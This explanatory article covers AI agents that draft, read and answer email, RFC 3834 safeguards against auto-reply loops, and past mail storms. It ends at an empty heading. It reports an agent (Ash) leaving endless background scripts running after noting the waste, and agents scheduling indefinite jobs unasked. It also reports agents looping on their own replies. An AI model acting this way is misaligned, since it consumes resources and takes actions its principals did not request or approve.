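# Email between AI agents: loops, longer messages and agreements nobody read

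## What happens when an AI agent handles the mail at each end

Email between AI agents is correspondence in which software writes, reads or answers messages for the people at both ends. An AI agent here is a program that combines a large language model (a system that produces text in response to text) with access to a mailbox. Its principal is the person or organisation it reads or writes mail for. Most AI tools that software companies added to email from 2023 onwards helped a person who still opened and sent each message. By the end of 2026, some products could also sort an inbox unprompted, and some could send and answer mail without waiting for a person.

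Programs that answer mail are far older than language models. An automatic responder, such as an out-of-office notice, answers incoming mail by fixed rules, and two of them can start a mail loop, in which each automatic message triggers the next. Unlike these programs, an AI agent writes a new message each time. That message can contain a price or a promise, and the software at the other end may act on it before any person has seen it.

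A drafting agent writes a message for its principal, who may or may not read it before it goes out. A reading agent summarises incoming mail, sorts it or extracts tasks from it. A replying agent reads a message and sends an answer without waiting for a person. A single product often does more than one of these jobs, so the names refer to what the software does with a particular message.

### One order for lunch

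Suppose Dana needs 200 lunches on 14 May, Lee runs a catering firm, and both use AI agents for email. Dana types a one-line instruction to ask Lee's firm for the lunches. Dana's agent expands it into a full message with a greeting, the request and a polite close. It may also add something Dana never mentioned, such as a question about delivery times.

The draft may then stop at a send gate, where it waits until a person approves it. How much the gate prevents depends on how closely that person reads the draft. Without a gate, the message leaves as soon as the agent finishes it, and the mail servers usually deliver it within seconds.

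An agent that reads Lee's mail could just show Lee a line such as "request for 200 lunches, 14 May", but in this example it also replies. It offers the lunches at £9 each, or £1,800 in total, provided that Dana confirms the numbers by 7 May. After that date, a cancellation fee applies.

When the offer arrives, Dana's agent reads it and may summarize it in one line at the top of Dana's inbox. If that line leaves out 7 May, Dana won't learn about the date without opening the message. Dana may then confirm, an agent with permission may confirm for Dana, or the date may pass with no confirmation. By this point Dana may have typed one sentence and read one, and Lee may have typed and read nothing, although Lee's firm may soon be buying food for 200.

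### What travels with the message

An email consists of a message and an envelope. The message contains the body that people read and, above it, header fields, which are labelled lines of data such as From and Subject. Mail programs display a few of these fields and hide the rest. The envelope holds the recipients' addresses and an address for error reports. Servers exchange it when they pass the message along under the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol.

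Servers deliver mail using the envelope addresses and ignore the From and To lines, so the two sets of addresses can differ. For example, a company that sends invoices through an outside service may put its own address in From while the envelope carries the service's address. The last server to handle the message copies the envelope's sender address into a header field called Return-Path. Bounces (notices that a message failed to arrive) go to that address, and automatic responses should too. A person who presses "reply" normally answers the From address, or the Reply-To address if the sender supplied one. An agent that uses the ordinary reply function does the same.

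Other fields tie messages together. The sending software gives each message a Message-ID, a string that no other message should share. A reply copies the earlier message's identifier into a field called In-Reply-To, and adds it to References, which lists the earlier messages in the conversation. Some of the header fields on the offer from Lee's agent might look like this:

```
Return-Path: <orders@lee-catering.example>
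From: Lee's Catering <orders@lee-catering.example>
To: Dana <dana@office.example>
Subject: Re: Lunch for 200 on 14 May
Message-ID: <b72@lee-catering.example>
In-Reply-To: <a41@office.example>
References: <a41@office.example>
```

A mail program can use these fields to group the request and the offer into one thread and to estimate how long a conversation has become. Many programs also compare subject lines when grouping messages. None of the fields above records whether Lee or an agent wrote the text. A standard field called Auto-Submitted can mark mail that a program sends without a person, but the sending software has to add it.

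Mail programs also tend to copy earlier messages below a reply. An agent that opens Lee's offer therefore usually gets Dana's request too, and can follow the conversation without stored memory.

### Where a person still reads the full text

The jobs that agents do at each end combine into nine cases. For a message from Dana to Lee, the table shows who has read the full text by the time a person or program acts on it.

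| | Lee reads the message | Lee reads only a summary | Lee's agent replies by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana writes it | Dana and Lee | Dana | Dana |
| Dana's agent drafts it and Dana approves it | Dana and Lee | Dana | Dana |
| Dana's agent drafts and sends it | Lee | Nobody | Nobody |

The table counts every approved draft as one that Dana has read from start to finish, which is a generous assumption. "Nobody" means only that nobody had read the text when the next step happened. The full text stays in both mailboxes in all nine cases, so someone could still read it later.

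The case can also change from one message to the next. Dana might write the request herself, which puts it in the top row, and Lee's agent might then send an offer that Dana sees only as a summary, so nobody has read the offer in full. In the lunch order, an unread offer matters more than an unread request, since the offer contains the deadline and the fee while the request contains only a number and a date.

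### What Gmail and Outlook do

On 10 November 2026 Google (2026) began to extend two AI tools in Gmail to all adult users of Workspace, its office suite for companies and schools. Until then only personal accounts and certain Workspace editions had them. One tool places a summary of the key points and replies at the top of a long thread. The other, Help me write, drafts a complete email from a short prompt or reworks existing text. Both tools are on by default for people who have Gmail's "smart features" enabled, but users and administrators can turn them off.

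Dana and Lee could therefore each have a drafting agent and a reading agent without having chosen either. People still have to open the thread, where the full text appears below the summary, and press send. If one person relied on Help me write and the other on the summary, their exchange would fall in the middle cell of the table. A two-message thread like the lunch order may not get a summary, since Google says the feature is for long threads.

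AI Inbox, another Gmail tool, can influence which threads Dana chooses to open, whereas a thread summary appears only after that choice. Mehta (2026), in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*, reported in October that AI Inbox was reaching Workspace accounts. It summarizes important messages, as well as events that may need urgent attention, and Google had earlier added a way for subscribers to reply directly. At that point Google offered it only to English-speaking users in the United States, so Lee, who quotes prices in pounds, probably could not have used it.

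Microsoft's counterpart in Outlook is Copilot. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook* (February 2026), Copilot extracts the key points of a thread and drafts full-length messages using the thread and information from the user's organisation. It also rates each message on arrival as high, normal or low priority and gives a reason. Microsoft tells users to review, edit and verify whatever Copilot creates.

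According to the same page, Copilot works only on a user's primary mailbox, not on group, shared or delegated mailboxes. Many small firms take orders at a shared address. If Lee's firm did so, Copilot in Outlook would not act on Dana's request, at least under the terms Microsoft described in February.

According to Microsoft, Copilot can also archive, delete and move messages, mark them as junk and create inbox rules. A rule keeps working after the user has forgotten it, so one that moves supplier mail to a folder would also move Lee's offer before Dana had seen the message or a summary.

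Copilot came to need less prompting during 2026. In April, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Microsoft adds agentic Copilot tools to Outlook inbox* that Copilot could triage mail and reschedule calendar conflicts before the user asked, through Microsoft's early-access programme, Frontier. Microsoft scheduled a side-by-side drafting view for July and August, on by default for people with a Copilot licence. Its October redesign added a list of long-running tasks, including agent activity, which suggests that the company expects some of this work to continue while the user does something else.

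### Agents that send, and agents with their own address

An agent can send mail only if its developer and the mail provider give it a function for sending. An agent that can only create drafts has a built-in send gate, because each draft stays in the mailbox until a person sends it. If the agent can send mail itself, there is no gate unless somebody adds one.

Many agents reach Gmail through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format in which AI systems call outside tools. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, reported that Google had opened its own MCP servers for Workspace to general use on 24 November 2026. From 1 February 2027, Google's terms will require any tool that an AI agent drives to go through these servers. When Smith wrote, an ordinary developer's agent could use the Gmail server to search mail, read threads, create drafts and apply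 labels, but Google reserved sending, replying and forwarding for unnamed partners. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already advertised all three for its own Gmail connection.

Smith's description was soon out of date. A day later, Kowalski (2026) reported in *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* that the additions included sending, replying and forwarding. The new terms remain in force. According to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*, business customers and developers complained that the controls could make it harder to build agents that use such data. As Smith noted, the rule does not cover programs without AI, so a conventional automatic responder can continue to operate as before.

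An agent that works in Dana's mailbox normally sends mail from Dana's address, but an agent can also have its own mailbox. On 8 October 2026, the head of Google Cloud announced the Gemini agent in *Gemini at Work 2026* (Kurian, 2026). It works inside Gmail, Calendar and the other Workspace programs and keeps one memory across them. Dotson reported that it can also create smaller "coworker" agents with their own storage and email addresses, in the form @agents.company.com (*Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent to change enterprise work*, 2026).

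These coworker agents can access only what the user or the user's colleagues give them. This protects the rest of Dana's mail, but the agent may lack facts it needs. If Dana handed the lunch order to a coworker agent and a colleague then wrote to Dana that only 150 people were coming, the agent would go on ordering for 200 until somebody told it. Sood (2026) reported in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* that, as of the October announcement, Google offered the Gemini agent only to enterprise customers in a private preview.

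Microsoft has a similar arrangement. It distinguishes agents that act on behalf of a user, agents that act as an application, and agents that have their own user identity, which they use in Outlook and Teams. It calls the accounts behind these identities "agentic users". Microsoft says the mailbox typically appears within 10 to 15 minutes of the account getting a licence, though it can take a day. Deleting the agent also deletes its account. If Dana's company deleted the agent in early May, Lee might find that the address that had accepted the offer no longer existed.

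A replying agent needs something to trigger it. In November 2025, Microsoft let agents in its Frontier programme receive a notification whenever someone emailed them or mentioned them in an email conversation (Microsoft, 2025). An incoming message can then start the agent without human action, and whoever configured the agent determines whether it replies. Agents with their own identity were to stay in preview after 1 May 2026, according to 365community.online's *Microsoft Agent 365 FAQ*. A developer who does not want to wait can build a basic replying agent from an email address, a language model and a short script.

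### How much mail has agents at both ends

Nobody appears to have published figures on how much these products are used. The available evidence is company documentation and press reports about email, which describe what the software can do and who can get it. Availability is a poor substitute for usage figures, since a tool that is on by default may still go unused in most accounts.

Researchers would find it hard to count agent-handled messages from the mail itself. When Lee reads an agent's summary of Dana's request, nothing Dana receives shows it. A draft that Dana approves can go out from Dana's address with the same kinds of header fields as a message Dana typed. Even with a large archive of email, researchers would have to guess from the wording which messages an agent had written, and they would have no way to tell which ones an agent had read.

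The mail providers are better placed. If both correspondents use Gmail, Google could in principle match drafts from Help me write with the summaries it generates for the recipient. Its new terms may also help. Smith reported that developers now tick a box to declare that AI drives their software, and that from February 2027 their agents must use Google's own servers. Google could then count the messages that declared agents send through Gmail, although it still couldn't see what happens to those messages in an Outlook mailbox.

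## How two automatic responders fall into a loop, and the rules that prevent it

Two programs that answer every message they receive are enough to create a mail loop. Suppose Dana emails Lee her request for 200 lunches at 09:00 on a Monday and then starts a week's holiday, and Lee is away too. Neither has an AI agent, but both have switched on a crude out-of-office program that answers every message with a fixed notice after 30 seconds.

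At 09:00:30 Lee's program replies that Lee is away. The notice reaches Dana's mailbox as an ordinary new message, so at 09:01:00 Dana's program replies that Dana is away. Lee's program treats that notice as new mail and sends its own again at 09:01:30. Each notice triggers the next, and neither program keeps a record that could stop the loop. By 09:00 on Tuesday the two programs have sent 2,880 notices, and Dana's request is below 1,440 of them in Lee's inbox.

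Microsoft's *mitigating mail loops when using auto reply in exchange 2010* describes the same sequence for Exchange, the company's mail server. It warns that the traffic can amount to a denial of service at both ends, keeping the servers too busy to handle other mail.

### How fast a loop grows

Whether an exchange dies out, runs on or explodes depends on how many automatic messages each message triggers on average. Call this number R. One message leads to R messages in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, counting the first message, is

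1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If half of all messages trigger one automatic reply, R is 0.5 and the expected total is 2 messages. The total rises to 10 when R is 0.9 and to 100 when R is 0.99. A safeguard therefore doesn't have to catch every automatic message. A check that misses one in ten leaves R at about 0.1, and the exchange usually ends at once.

In the example, each message triggers exactly one reply, so R is 1, the sum has no limit, and the loop continues until something outside it changes, such as Dana coming back to work. One reply every 30 seconds makes 2,880 messages a day. If R is 1 only on average, with some messages triggering no reply and others two, chance will eventually end the exchange, although the expected total is still infinite.

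When R is above 1, the number of messages tends to grow with each round. In one form of this, each message that arrives sets off several more. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, calls this "sorcerer's apprentice" mode, a term from programmers' slang.

Suppose Dana sends her request to three caterers at once, with all the addresses visible, and all four mailboxes run a program that replies to all. The request triggers three replies. Each reply reaches three other mailboxes and triggers three more. R is therefore 3, and the first four rounds contain 3, 9, 27 and 81 messages. The tenth round, five minutes after the request, contains 59,049.

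Something similar, though slower, happened on 5 October 2023. *Autoresponders gone wild* (Lewis, 2023) reports that a company had emailed a request to connect networks to every address it could find for an internet exchange in Dublin, and that several recipients had automatic responders. The replies began at about 05:49 US Eastern time. Nearly nine hours later, the support system of one recipient, Edgio, was still emailing the whole list several times a minute. Lewis, a network engineer who was receiving these emails, suspected that Edgio's system and one at Meta were answering each other, though Meta's replies did not go to the whole list. If Lewis was right, the two systems had settled into a loop with an R of about 1, in which half the messages went to the whole list.

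### The rules of RFC 3834

Moore's document, RFC 3834, is a standard for programs that answer mail. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the technical standards for email, published it in August 2004. It forbids a responder to "blindly send a response for every message received", which rules out the two programs in the example. Most of its other rules use "should" rather than "must", which in IETF documents allows a developer to depart from a rule for a good reason.

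The rules depend on the type of responder. An out-of-office program is a personal responder because it answers for one address. A service responder, such as a program that sends out files on request, answers people who presumably expect an automatic response. Moore's definition of a personal responder also covers any program that takes mail for a single address, classifies the content and answers accordingly. That description fits a replying agent in Lee's mailbox, although Moore wrote it long before such agents existed.

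The first safeguard is the Auto-Submitted header field, which has three standard values:

- `auto-replied` marks a program's direct answer to another message, such as Lee's notice.
- `auto-generated` marks mail that a program sends without a message to answer, such as a nightly backup report. It must not appear on a direct answer.
- `no` means that a person sent the message. People's mail normally has no Auto-Submitted field at all, so this value is rarely necessary.

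A message can have only one Auto-Submitted field. Extra parameters can follow the value after a semicolon, and a comment in parentheses can explain why the message was sent automatically. Anyone who wants to add a new value has to publish it in an RFC with the IETF's agreement.

Responders should not answer a message whose Auto-Submitted field has any value other than "no". If Lee's program adds the field and Dana's program checks for it, the exchange ends after two messages, the request and Lee's notice. The field is meant for messages that no person submitted by hand, so a draft that Dana's agent wrote and Dana sent would normally go without it, while a message that the agent sent by itself should have it.

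The second safeguard is an empty return address in the envelope, which mail software writes as `<>`. Lee's program may use one. A responder that sends its answers to the Return-Path then has nowhere to send a reply, and Moore forbids it to try. *SMTP* (Klensin, 2008), the specification of the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, also requires every bounce to have an empty return address and forbids servers to send a bounce to one. Otherwise two servers could return each other's undeliverable bounces forever.

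The two standards differ on empty return addresses. Klensin says that mail should have a real return address unless a standard requires an empty one, and Moore permits an empty one but doesn't require it. A developer can satisfy both by using a real address that never answers mail, which Moore also allows.

The third rule is that an out-of-office program should reply only to the Return-Path. A person may have put an entire mailing list in Reply-To, assuming that anyone who replied would understand who would receive the message. The From field can also contain several addresses. The Return-Path contains only one, which on list mail usually belongs to the software that handles the list's errors. An agent that uses the ordinary reply function breaks this rule because that function sends replies to the Reply-To or From addresses.

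An automatic response should also have only one recipient. In the example with three caterers, each caterer's program then answers only Dana, and Dana's program answers each of them, so the explosion becomes three separate loops, each with an R of 1. The rule limits the growth, but another safeguard has to end the loops. A mailing list counts as one recipient even if it passes the message to thousands of people, so an out-of-office program should answer only if its owner's address appears among the recipients. It may also ignore mail with the header fields that list software adds.

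The fifth safeguard is to keep a record of recent replies, so that an out-of-office program does not send the same notice to the same sender twice within several days. Moore recommends seven days as the default. Lee's program would answer Dana's request but not Dana's notice, because it had already answered Dana that week.

Unlike the Auto-Submitted field, this works even if the other program follows no rules. The table shows how many messages, including the request, the exchange between Dana and Lee would contain if the programs used only the safeguard in each row.

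| Safeguard | Messages in total |
|---|---|
| None | No limit |
| Lee's program marks its notices, but Dana's program ignores the mark | No limit |
| Lee's program marks its notices, and Dana's program checks for the mark | 2 |
| Only Lee's program keeps a list of the senders it has answered | 3 |
| Only Dana's program keeps such a list | 4 |

Finally, a notice should be short plain text that repeats little of the message it answers. This limits how much data a loop produces, though it doesn't stop the loop. If each notice is one kilobyte long, the 2,880 notices from a day-long loop take up less than 3 megabytes. If each notice also contained all the earlier ones, the total would be about 4.1 gigabytes. The rule also makes responders less useful to spammers, who could otherwise forge Dana's address and have Lee's program deliver their text to Dana.

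Under these rules, Lee's notice might look like this when it reaches Dana's mailbox:

```
Return-Path: <>
From: Lee <orders@lee-catering.example>
To: dana@office.example
Date: Mon, 12 Apr 2027 09:00:30 +0100
Subject: Auto: away from my mail
Message-ID: <c10@lee-catering.example>
In-Reply-To: <a41@office.example>
References: <a41@office.example>
Auto-Submitted: auto-replied

I am away until Monday 19 April.
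```

The "Auto:" in the subject line is for human readers. Moore warns against writing software that relies on it, since mail programs may translate the prefix or use it in other ways. Lee's program can also use the envelope to request that servers send no delivery reports for the notice, which prevents one more automatic message.

### Counting hops

Mail servers have their own loop check, but it catches a different kind of loop. Each server that handles a message adds a Received header field. Klensin describes counting these fields as an effective way to detect loops, and says servers that do this should normally set the limit at 100 or more.

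The check works when the same message keeps circulating. Dana might forward her office mail to her home address and later forward her home mail back to the office. A message would then travel back and forth between the two servers. If each round trip added two Received fields, a server with a limit of 100 would stop the message after about 50 round trips.

Two out-of-office programs never reach the limit, because every notice is a new message with its own short list of Received fields. If mail from Lee to Dana passes through three servers, the thousandth notice has three fields, just like the first. According to Axway's *Detecting routing and message loops using EMF*, a support article for a mail security product, the product automatically detects a circulating message when it finds 100 Received fields. But for a loop of new messages, an administrator has to work out what they have in common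 and write a rule to stop them.

A low limit would catch circulating messages sooner, but it would also reject some legitimate mail. In *suspected mail loop* (2023), a discussion among users of the Exim mail server, Graeme Vetterlein reported a message from IBM that had passed through 29 servers, all apparently legitimate. Another user's servers had a limit of 50, which is also the default in Postfix, another common mail server. That limit would have let the IBM message through, but it is half the number that Klensin recommends.

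### Loops between programs and storms between people

In August 2022, a single out-of-office program got into a loop with itself. It belonged to someone at RIPE, the forum for European network operators, and it replied to a message on one of RIPE's mailing lists. The list sent the reply to all its subscribers, including the program's owner, and the program answered that copy too. *Autoresponders* (González Berdasco, 2022) reports that the list received 477 copies of the reply.

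González Berdasco, who worked at Spain's national computer security incident team, compared the program's behaviour with the rules in RFC 3834. The program had replied to a mailing list, even though a field in the list's messages identified them as list mail. It had also answered its own notice, and it had not waited before answering the same sender again. In addition, it started running only when its owner returned to the office. Avoiding any one of the first three mistakes would have prevented the flood.

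People mostly caused a more famous case, Microsoft's "Bedlam DL3" storm, which CBS News dates to 1997 in a report on a later, similar storm at the company. An employee noticed they were on an unfamiliar mailing list of that name and emailed the whole list asking to be removed. Some people replied to everyone with "Me too!", and others replied to everyone asking people to stop.

Microsoft's *Me Too!* (2004) estimates that the servers carried about 15.6 million messages (195 gigabytes) in roughly an hour and took two days to recover. These rough totals assume that 1,000 of the list's 13,000 members replied, which makes 13 million messages, and that 200 of the 1,000 had asked for automatic receipts, which adds 2.6 million. Only about a sixth of the estimated traffic was therefore automatic, and it did not form a loop because the receipts did not trigger further receipts. A software fault made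 matters worse, because the mail software crashed after sending a message to 8,000 recipients and sent it to the same 8,000 again after each restart.

Programs can also produce a flood without a loop. In 2006 somebody at Microsoft sent a message to a list of 2,500 people with the list's own address in the From field, and then tried to recall it. Each recipient's copy of Outlook reported to the apparent sender whether the recall had worked, so 2,500 reports each went to 2,500 people. Microsoft's *It’s Bedlam all over again…* (2006) counts 6.25 million messages, totaling about 36 gigabytes, which delayed mail for several hours. The flood ended because no program answered the reports. A single average value of R would describe this case badly, because the first message triggered 2,500 automatic messages and each of those triggered none.

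The largest of these incidents also involved people replying to each other. On 14 November 2016, a software error sent one message to about 840,000 accounts in NHSmail, the email system of England's health service, and recipients began replying to all. Digital Health News' *500m emails flood NHS during #replyallgate* (2017) reports 500 million emails in 75 minutes, compared with three to five million on a normal day. Around 600 messages to each account would produce that total.

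Reply-all storms and loops between automatic responders need different remedies. An Auto-Submitted field doesn't stop a person from pressing "reply all". After Bedlam DL3, Microsoft added a limit to Exchange on the number of recipients per message. The NHS turned off "reply all" and deleted the faulty list. A recipient limit would not affect Dana's and Lee's out-of-office programs, because they write to one address at a time. Those programs will also keep replying for as long as both are running, whereas people get tired of a storm.

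### Why loops still happen

Nobody checks whether a program follows RFC 3834 before it starts answering mail, and servers generally deliver its replies either way. The IETF still lists the RFC as a Proposed Standard, the entry grade it had in 2004. The wording matters more than the grade, because a developer can skip most of the safeguards and still obey every "must".

Some widely used software only partly follows the rules. *Identify auto generated Emails from headers* (David, 2021), an answer on a Microsoft support forum, shows an out-of-office notice from Exchange Online with the `Auto-Submitted` value `auto-generated`, which RFC 3834 forbids on a direct reply. A program that treats any value other than `no` as automatic will still recognise the notice, but one that looks only for `auto-replied` will miss it.

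Help-desk software can fail in a similar way. Its filters are supposed to discard automatic replies, but Atlassian's *Jira Service Management not rejecting or filtering automatic reply emails* reports that the product sometimes turned an Exchange out-of-office notice into a new support request. If the help desk also acknowledges new requests by email, the acknowledgement goes to the absent person's mailbox, and only the out-of-office program can then prevent a loop.

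Microsoft's *Suppression of Automatic Replies* describes the company's own header field for the same purpose, X-Auto-Response-Suppress, which a sender can set to "All" to prevent every kind of automatic reply. Exchange acts on this field, but other mail systems may not. For those systems, Microsoft recommends an older field, Precedence, with the value "bulk". RFC 3834 allows that field but does not recommend it, because programs interpret it in different ways. Microsoft concludes that Exchange has no guaranteed way to prevent these loops, and that prevention depends on "well-behaved" responders at the other end. Exchange 2010 therefore came with automatic replies to outside addresses switched off.

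The memory rule is more common, though the details vary. Microsoft's Out of Office Assistant replies once to each sender until the user switches it off and on again. Google says that Gmail may repeat its notice after four days, or sooner if the user edits the text. But users can bypass this limit without realising that it prevents loops. Microsoft advises people who want to answer every message to create an inbox rule instead of using the assistant. A commenter on Microsoft's Exchange blog warns that two colleagues who both do this can start a loop.

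In November 2025 a subscriber's automatic responder was answering every message on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group. Some members blamed the subscriber, but Giorgio Bonfiglio replied that many mail programs don't let people choose which messages to answer automatically. He added that it had become rare for a responder to answer the same sender every time.

Bernstein, in *Abuse of Internet e-mail*, points out that an attacker can also start a loop deliberately by sending one responder a message with another responder's address forged as the return address. Moore accepts that the rules can limit such attacks but can't prevent them all, since return addresses are easy to forge.

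The seven-day rule covers only notices that someone is away or too busy to reply, and it bars only repeats of the same response. It doesn't apply to a support desk that acknowledges every request, which may partly explain why the replies in October 2023 went on for so long. Read literally, at least, it also doesn't apply to an AI agent that writes a new answer each time.

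## Why agents that write fresh replies can keep a thread going

Suppose Dana and Lee replace their out-of-office programs with agents that write replies. The two agents settle the lunch order, and Lee's agent closes with "All confirmed for the 14th, thank you!" Dana's agent answers that Dana is looking forward to it, and Lee's agent thanks Dana for the kind note. Nothing is left to arrange, but each new message starts the agent that receives it. The thread stops only when one agent's language model classifies a message as needing no answer.

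In *Agent-to-Agent Communication Over Email*, Muhammad warns developers about "two bots politely thanking each other forever". Muhammad works for Nylas, which sells mailboxes for agents, and presents this as a risk to design for, but does not report a case of it happening.

### The old safeguards against a new kind of reply

In principle, RFC 3834 covers these agents as personal responders. An agent that followed the standard would mark its replies `auto-replied` and never answer a message that carried that mark. If both agents did this, Dana could type a request and get a marked offer from Lee's agent, but Dana's agent could not accept it. The rule would stop the negotiation along with the loop, so a developer whose product is supposed to negotiate has a good reason to ignore it.

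Even if a developer wants the Auto-Submitted field, the mail service may not add it. When an agent replies through Nylas, the platform fills in the In-Reply-To and References fields automatically. Muhammad does not say whether Nylas also adds Auto-Submitted, but describes the agent's mailbox as indistinguishable from a person's to anyone exchanging mail with it. Nylas's own customers can tell the two apart by looking up the account type, but Lee's agent, at the other end, has no access to that record.

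Most of the other safeguards fail for simpler reasons. An agent that needs an answer can't use an empty return address. Replying only to the Return-Path makes no difference when it matches the From address, as it does for Dana and Lee. The hop limit never takes effect, for the same reason it doesn't between two out-of-office programs.

The record of recent replies doesn't work any better for a negotiating agent. Applied strictly, it would let Lee's agent write to Dana only once a week, which is too seldom to agree on a menu. A looser version that blocked only repeated text would let through both "Thanks, see you on the 14th" and "Lovely, we look forward to Friday", because the wording is different.

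The single-recipient rule and hop counting remain useful against the problems they were meant for, but neither ends a polite exchange between two agents.

### How long the thread runs

The reply-rate formula still applies if R is the chance that an agent answers a message. The average number of messages after the first is R/(1 − R), which is 9 when R is 0.9 and 99 when R is 0.99. When R is 0.9, about half of all threads end within six further messages, while roughly one in ten reaches 22 or more. A developer who tests only a few threads could easily miss the long ones.

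An exchange will end if one agent leaves some messages unanswered, however often the other replies. If Lee's agent answers everything and Dana's answers nine messages in ten, a message from Dana leads to 19 more on average. If Dana's agent answers only half, the average falls to 3.

Assuming a fixed chance of replying is a simplification, since a real agent's chance of answering depends on what the message contains. It may also depend on the thread, because an agent that sees twenty earlier replies below the new message has twenty examples of answering and none of staying silent.

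R can exceed 1 even between two mailboxes, as a mistake in a real email deployment shows. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave several AI agents email accounts, their own virtual machines and access to the chat service Discord in February 2026. They told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept replying to messages it had already answered, because nobody had specified when to stop. The researchers first told it to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread mail.

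Only one agent had this fault, but suppose that Dana's and Lee's agents both had it. OpenClaw, the software in the experiment, wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default. If both agents woke at the same times and answered everything in their mailboxes, the total number of messages would double at every check, and one request would become 1,024 messages in five hours. If both agents answered only unread mail, R would fall to 1 at most. It might not fall any further, because each new reply from the other agent arrives unread.

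Muhammad's *Agent-to-Agent Email Communication* gives developers a sample script that would have an R of exactly 1 if both ends used it. Every 30 seconds, the script checks for unread messages whose subject lines start with "[agent]" and acknowledges each one with a message whose subject line starts the same way. In the guide, the script runs at one end only, where it does no harm. If both ends ran it, they would keep acknowledging each other's acknowledgements, exchanging at least 2,880 messages a day provided mail arrived within a few seconds.

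The guide's own message format has a field called `reply_requested`. Requests can include it and acknowledgements leave it out, but the script never checks it. If the script had answered only when the sender used this field to ask for a reply, the exchange would have ended after one acknowledgement. This reverses the logic of Auto-Submitted, because the agent stays silent unless the sender asks for an answer. The check works only between agents that share the format.

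### Four attempts to start a loop on Discord

Case study 4 in *Agents of Chaos* is the fullest experiment on loops between language-model agents. The agents also had email, but the experiment took place entirely on Discord, so it is evidence about chat.

Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one of them, Flux, offline. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more. Shapira and colleagues then tried to produce a real loop. A researcher who did not own the agents gave instructions to Flux and another agent, Ash, both running on the language model Kimi K2.5.

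The researcher first asked Ash to keep checking its files for recent changes until there were none. Ash found one changed file, waited about three minutes, declared the files stable and stopped.

For the second attempt, the researcher told Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor that same file, so that each check would create a change. Ash did not get stuck. It started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash listed wasted resources among the problems, but it left the scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

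In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own posts for those of a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code so the two could compare. Ash correctly described the mistake but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

In the fourth attempt, which produced the long exchange, the researcher told both agents to answer each of the other's posts with a comment and a new question. Without being asked, the agents then designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

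Shapira and colleagues originally reported that this exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. The project's website now gives a duration of about one hour, on 8 February, and no longer gives a token count. It also reports that the agents shut down their own relay jobs, whereas in the original version the loop lasted until the owner intervened. A corrections page for Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos* lists errors found by checking the paper against the Discord and session logs, and such a check may explain the change. The one-hour figure is probably the better one.

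Neither version shows that agents loop when left alone. In the fourth attempt, R was close to 1 because the agents had been told to answer every message with a question. The third attempt, in which two agents talked without such an instruction, ended in minutes. The researchers also found that their agents rarely acted on their own initiative and usually asked their owners for detailed directions. But a firm might well tell its email agent to answer every customer promptly and offer further help, which is similar to what the researcher told Ash and Flux.

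### Chats that nobody told to continue

Two cases from the workplace chat program Slack come closer to an unprompted loop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by an agent called Claudius, which reported to a "CEO" agent called Seymour Cash. Staff sometimes came in to find that the two had chatted all night, drifting from sales targets to "eternal transcendence". In one published excerpt, Cash announces an "ultimate final achievement", and Claudius answers this closing remark with another, an "ultimate final response".

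Claudius and Cash ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic partly attributes their shared blind spots to this. One agent can end an email thread by not replying, but two copies of the same model are likely to misjudge a message in the same way. Anthropic eventually stopped the all-night chats with more forceful instructions. These were 2025 models, and later ones may need fewer such instructions.

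The other case comes from the journalist Evan Ratliff, who staffed a start-up with AI agents. According to Newser's *Startup Founder Goes All-In on AI Workers, Chaos Ensues*, Ratliff joked to them that their weekend hikes sounded like the beginnings of a company offsite. Over two hours the agents posted 150 messages about dates, venues and the difficulty of various hikes. Ratliff had set them up so that any incoming message triggered them, just as new mail triggers an agent that answers email. According to R&D World, the discussion used up $30 of credit, or about 20 cents a message, before Ratliff shut the agents down.

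### Loops in products and in code

At least one commercial support agent has looped while serving customers. Gorgias, which makes customer-service software, reported in *AI Agent loop answer* (2024) that its agent began responding to its own outputs on 11 September 2024 and continued for two and a half hours, until the company reversed recent changes to the software. In this incident notice, published the same day, Gorgias acknowledged an effect on some customer interactions but did not say how many messages the agent sent or whether they went out by email or chat.

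The Gorgias agent kept its thread going by replying to its own messages. The out-of-office program that flooded the RIPE mailing list did the same, and Flux briefly made a similar mistake on Discord. An agent therefore needs a reliable way to recognise its own messages, such as a record of the Message-IDs it has sent. The sender's address is not enough when Dana and her agent share an account.

Unlimited loops also turn up in published code. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads an agent project's code without running it. The tool looks for places where the program could keep calling a language model, or repeating some other costly step, with no firm limit. They scanned 6,549 projects from GitHub. The tool flagged 74 possible loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

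That is about 0.7% of the projects. The true share is higher, since the researchers found seven more loops that their tool had missed. But these are loops that could happen, and the scan did not record how often any of them did. Fourteen of the 68 were conversations between several agents with no turn limit. In 26, the model's own output determined when to stop.

Most of the software kits behind these projects offer limits, such as a maximum number of turns. Hou and colleagues found that developers leave them out, set them to values that have no effect or put them in the wrong place. For instance, a limit on an inner step doesn't stop an outer loop from repeatedly restarting that step.

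Email makes the last mistake very easy to make. Dana's and Lee's agents each start when a message arrives, write one reply and finish. The loop passes through the mail servers between them, so neither program contains a loop and a scan of either would find nothing wrong. A limit of ten turns per run would not help either, because every incoming message starts a new run and resets the count. Hou and colleagues also excluded conversations that merely make no progress, because nobody can detect those from the code, so their study did not cover the endless exchange of thanks.

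### Stopping rules and how they fail

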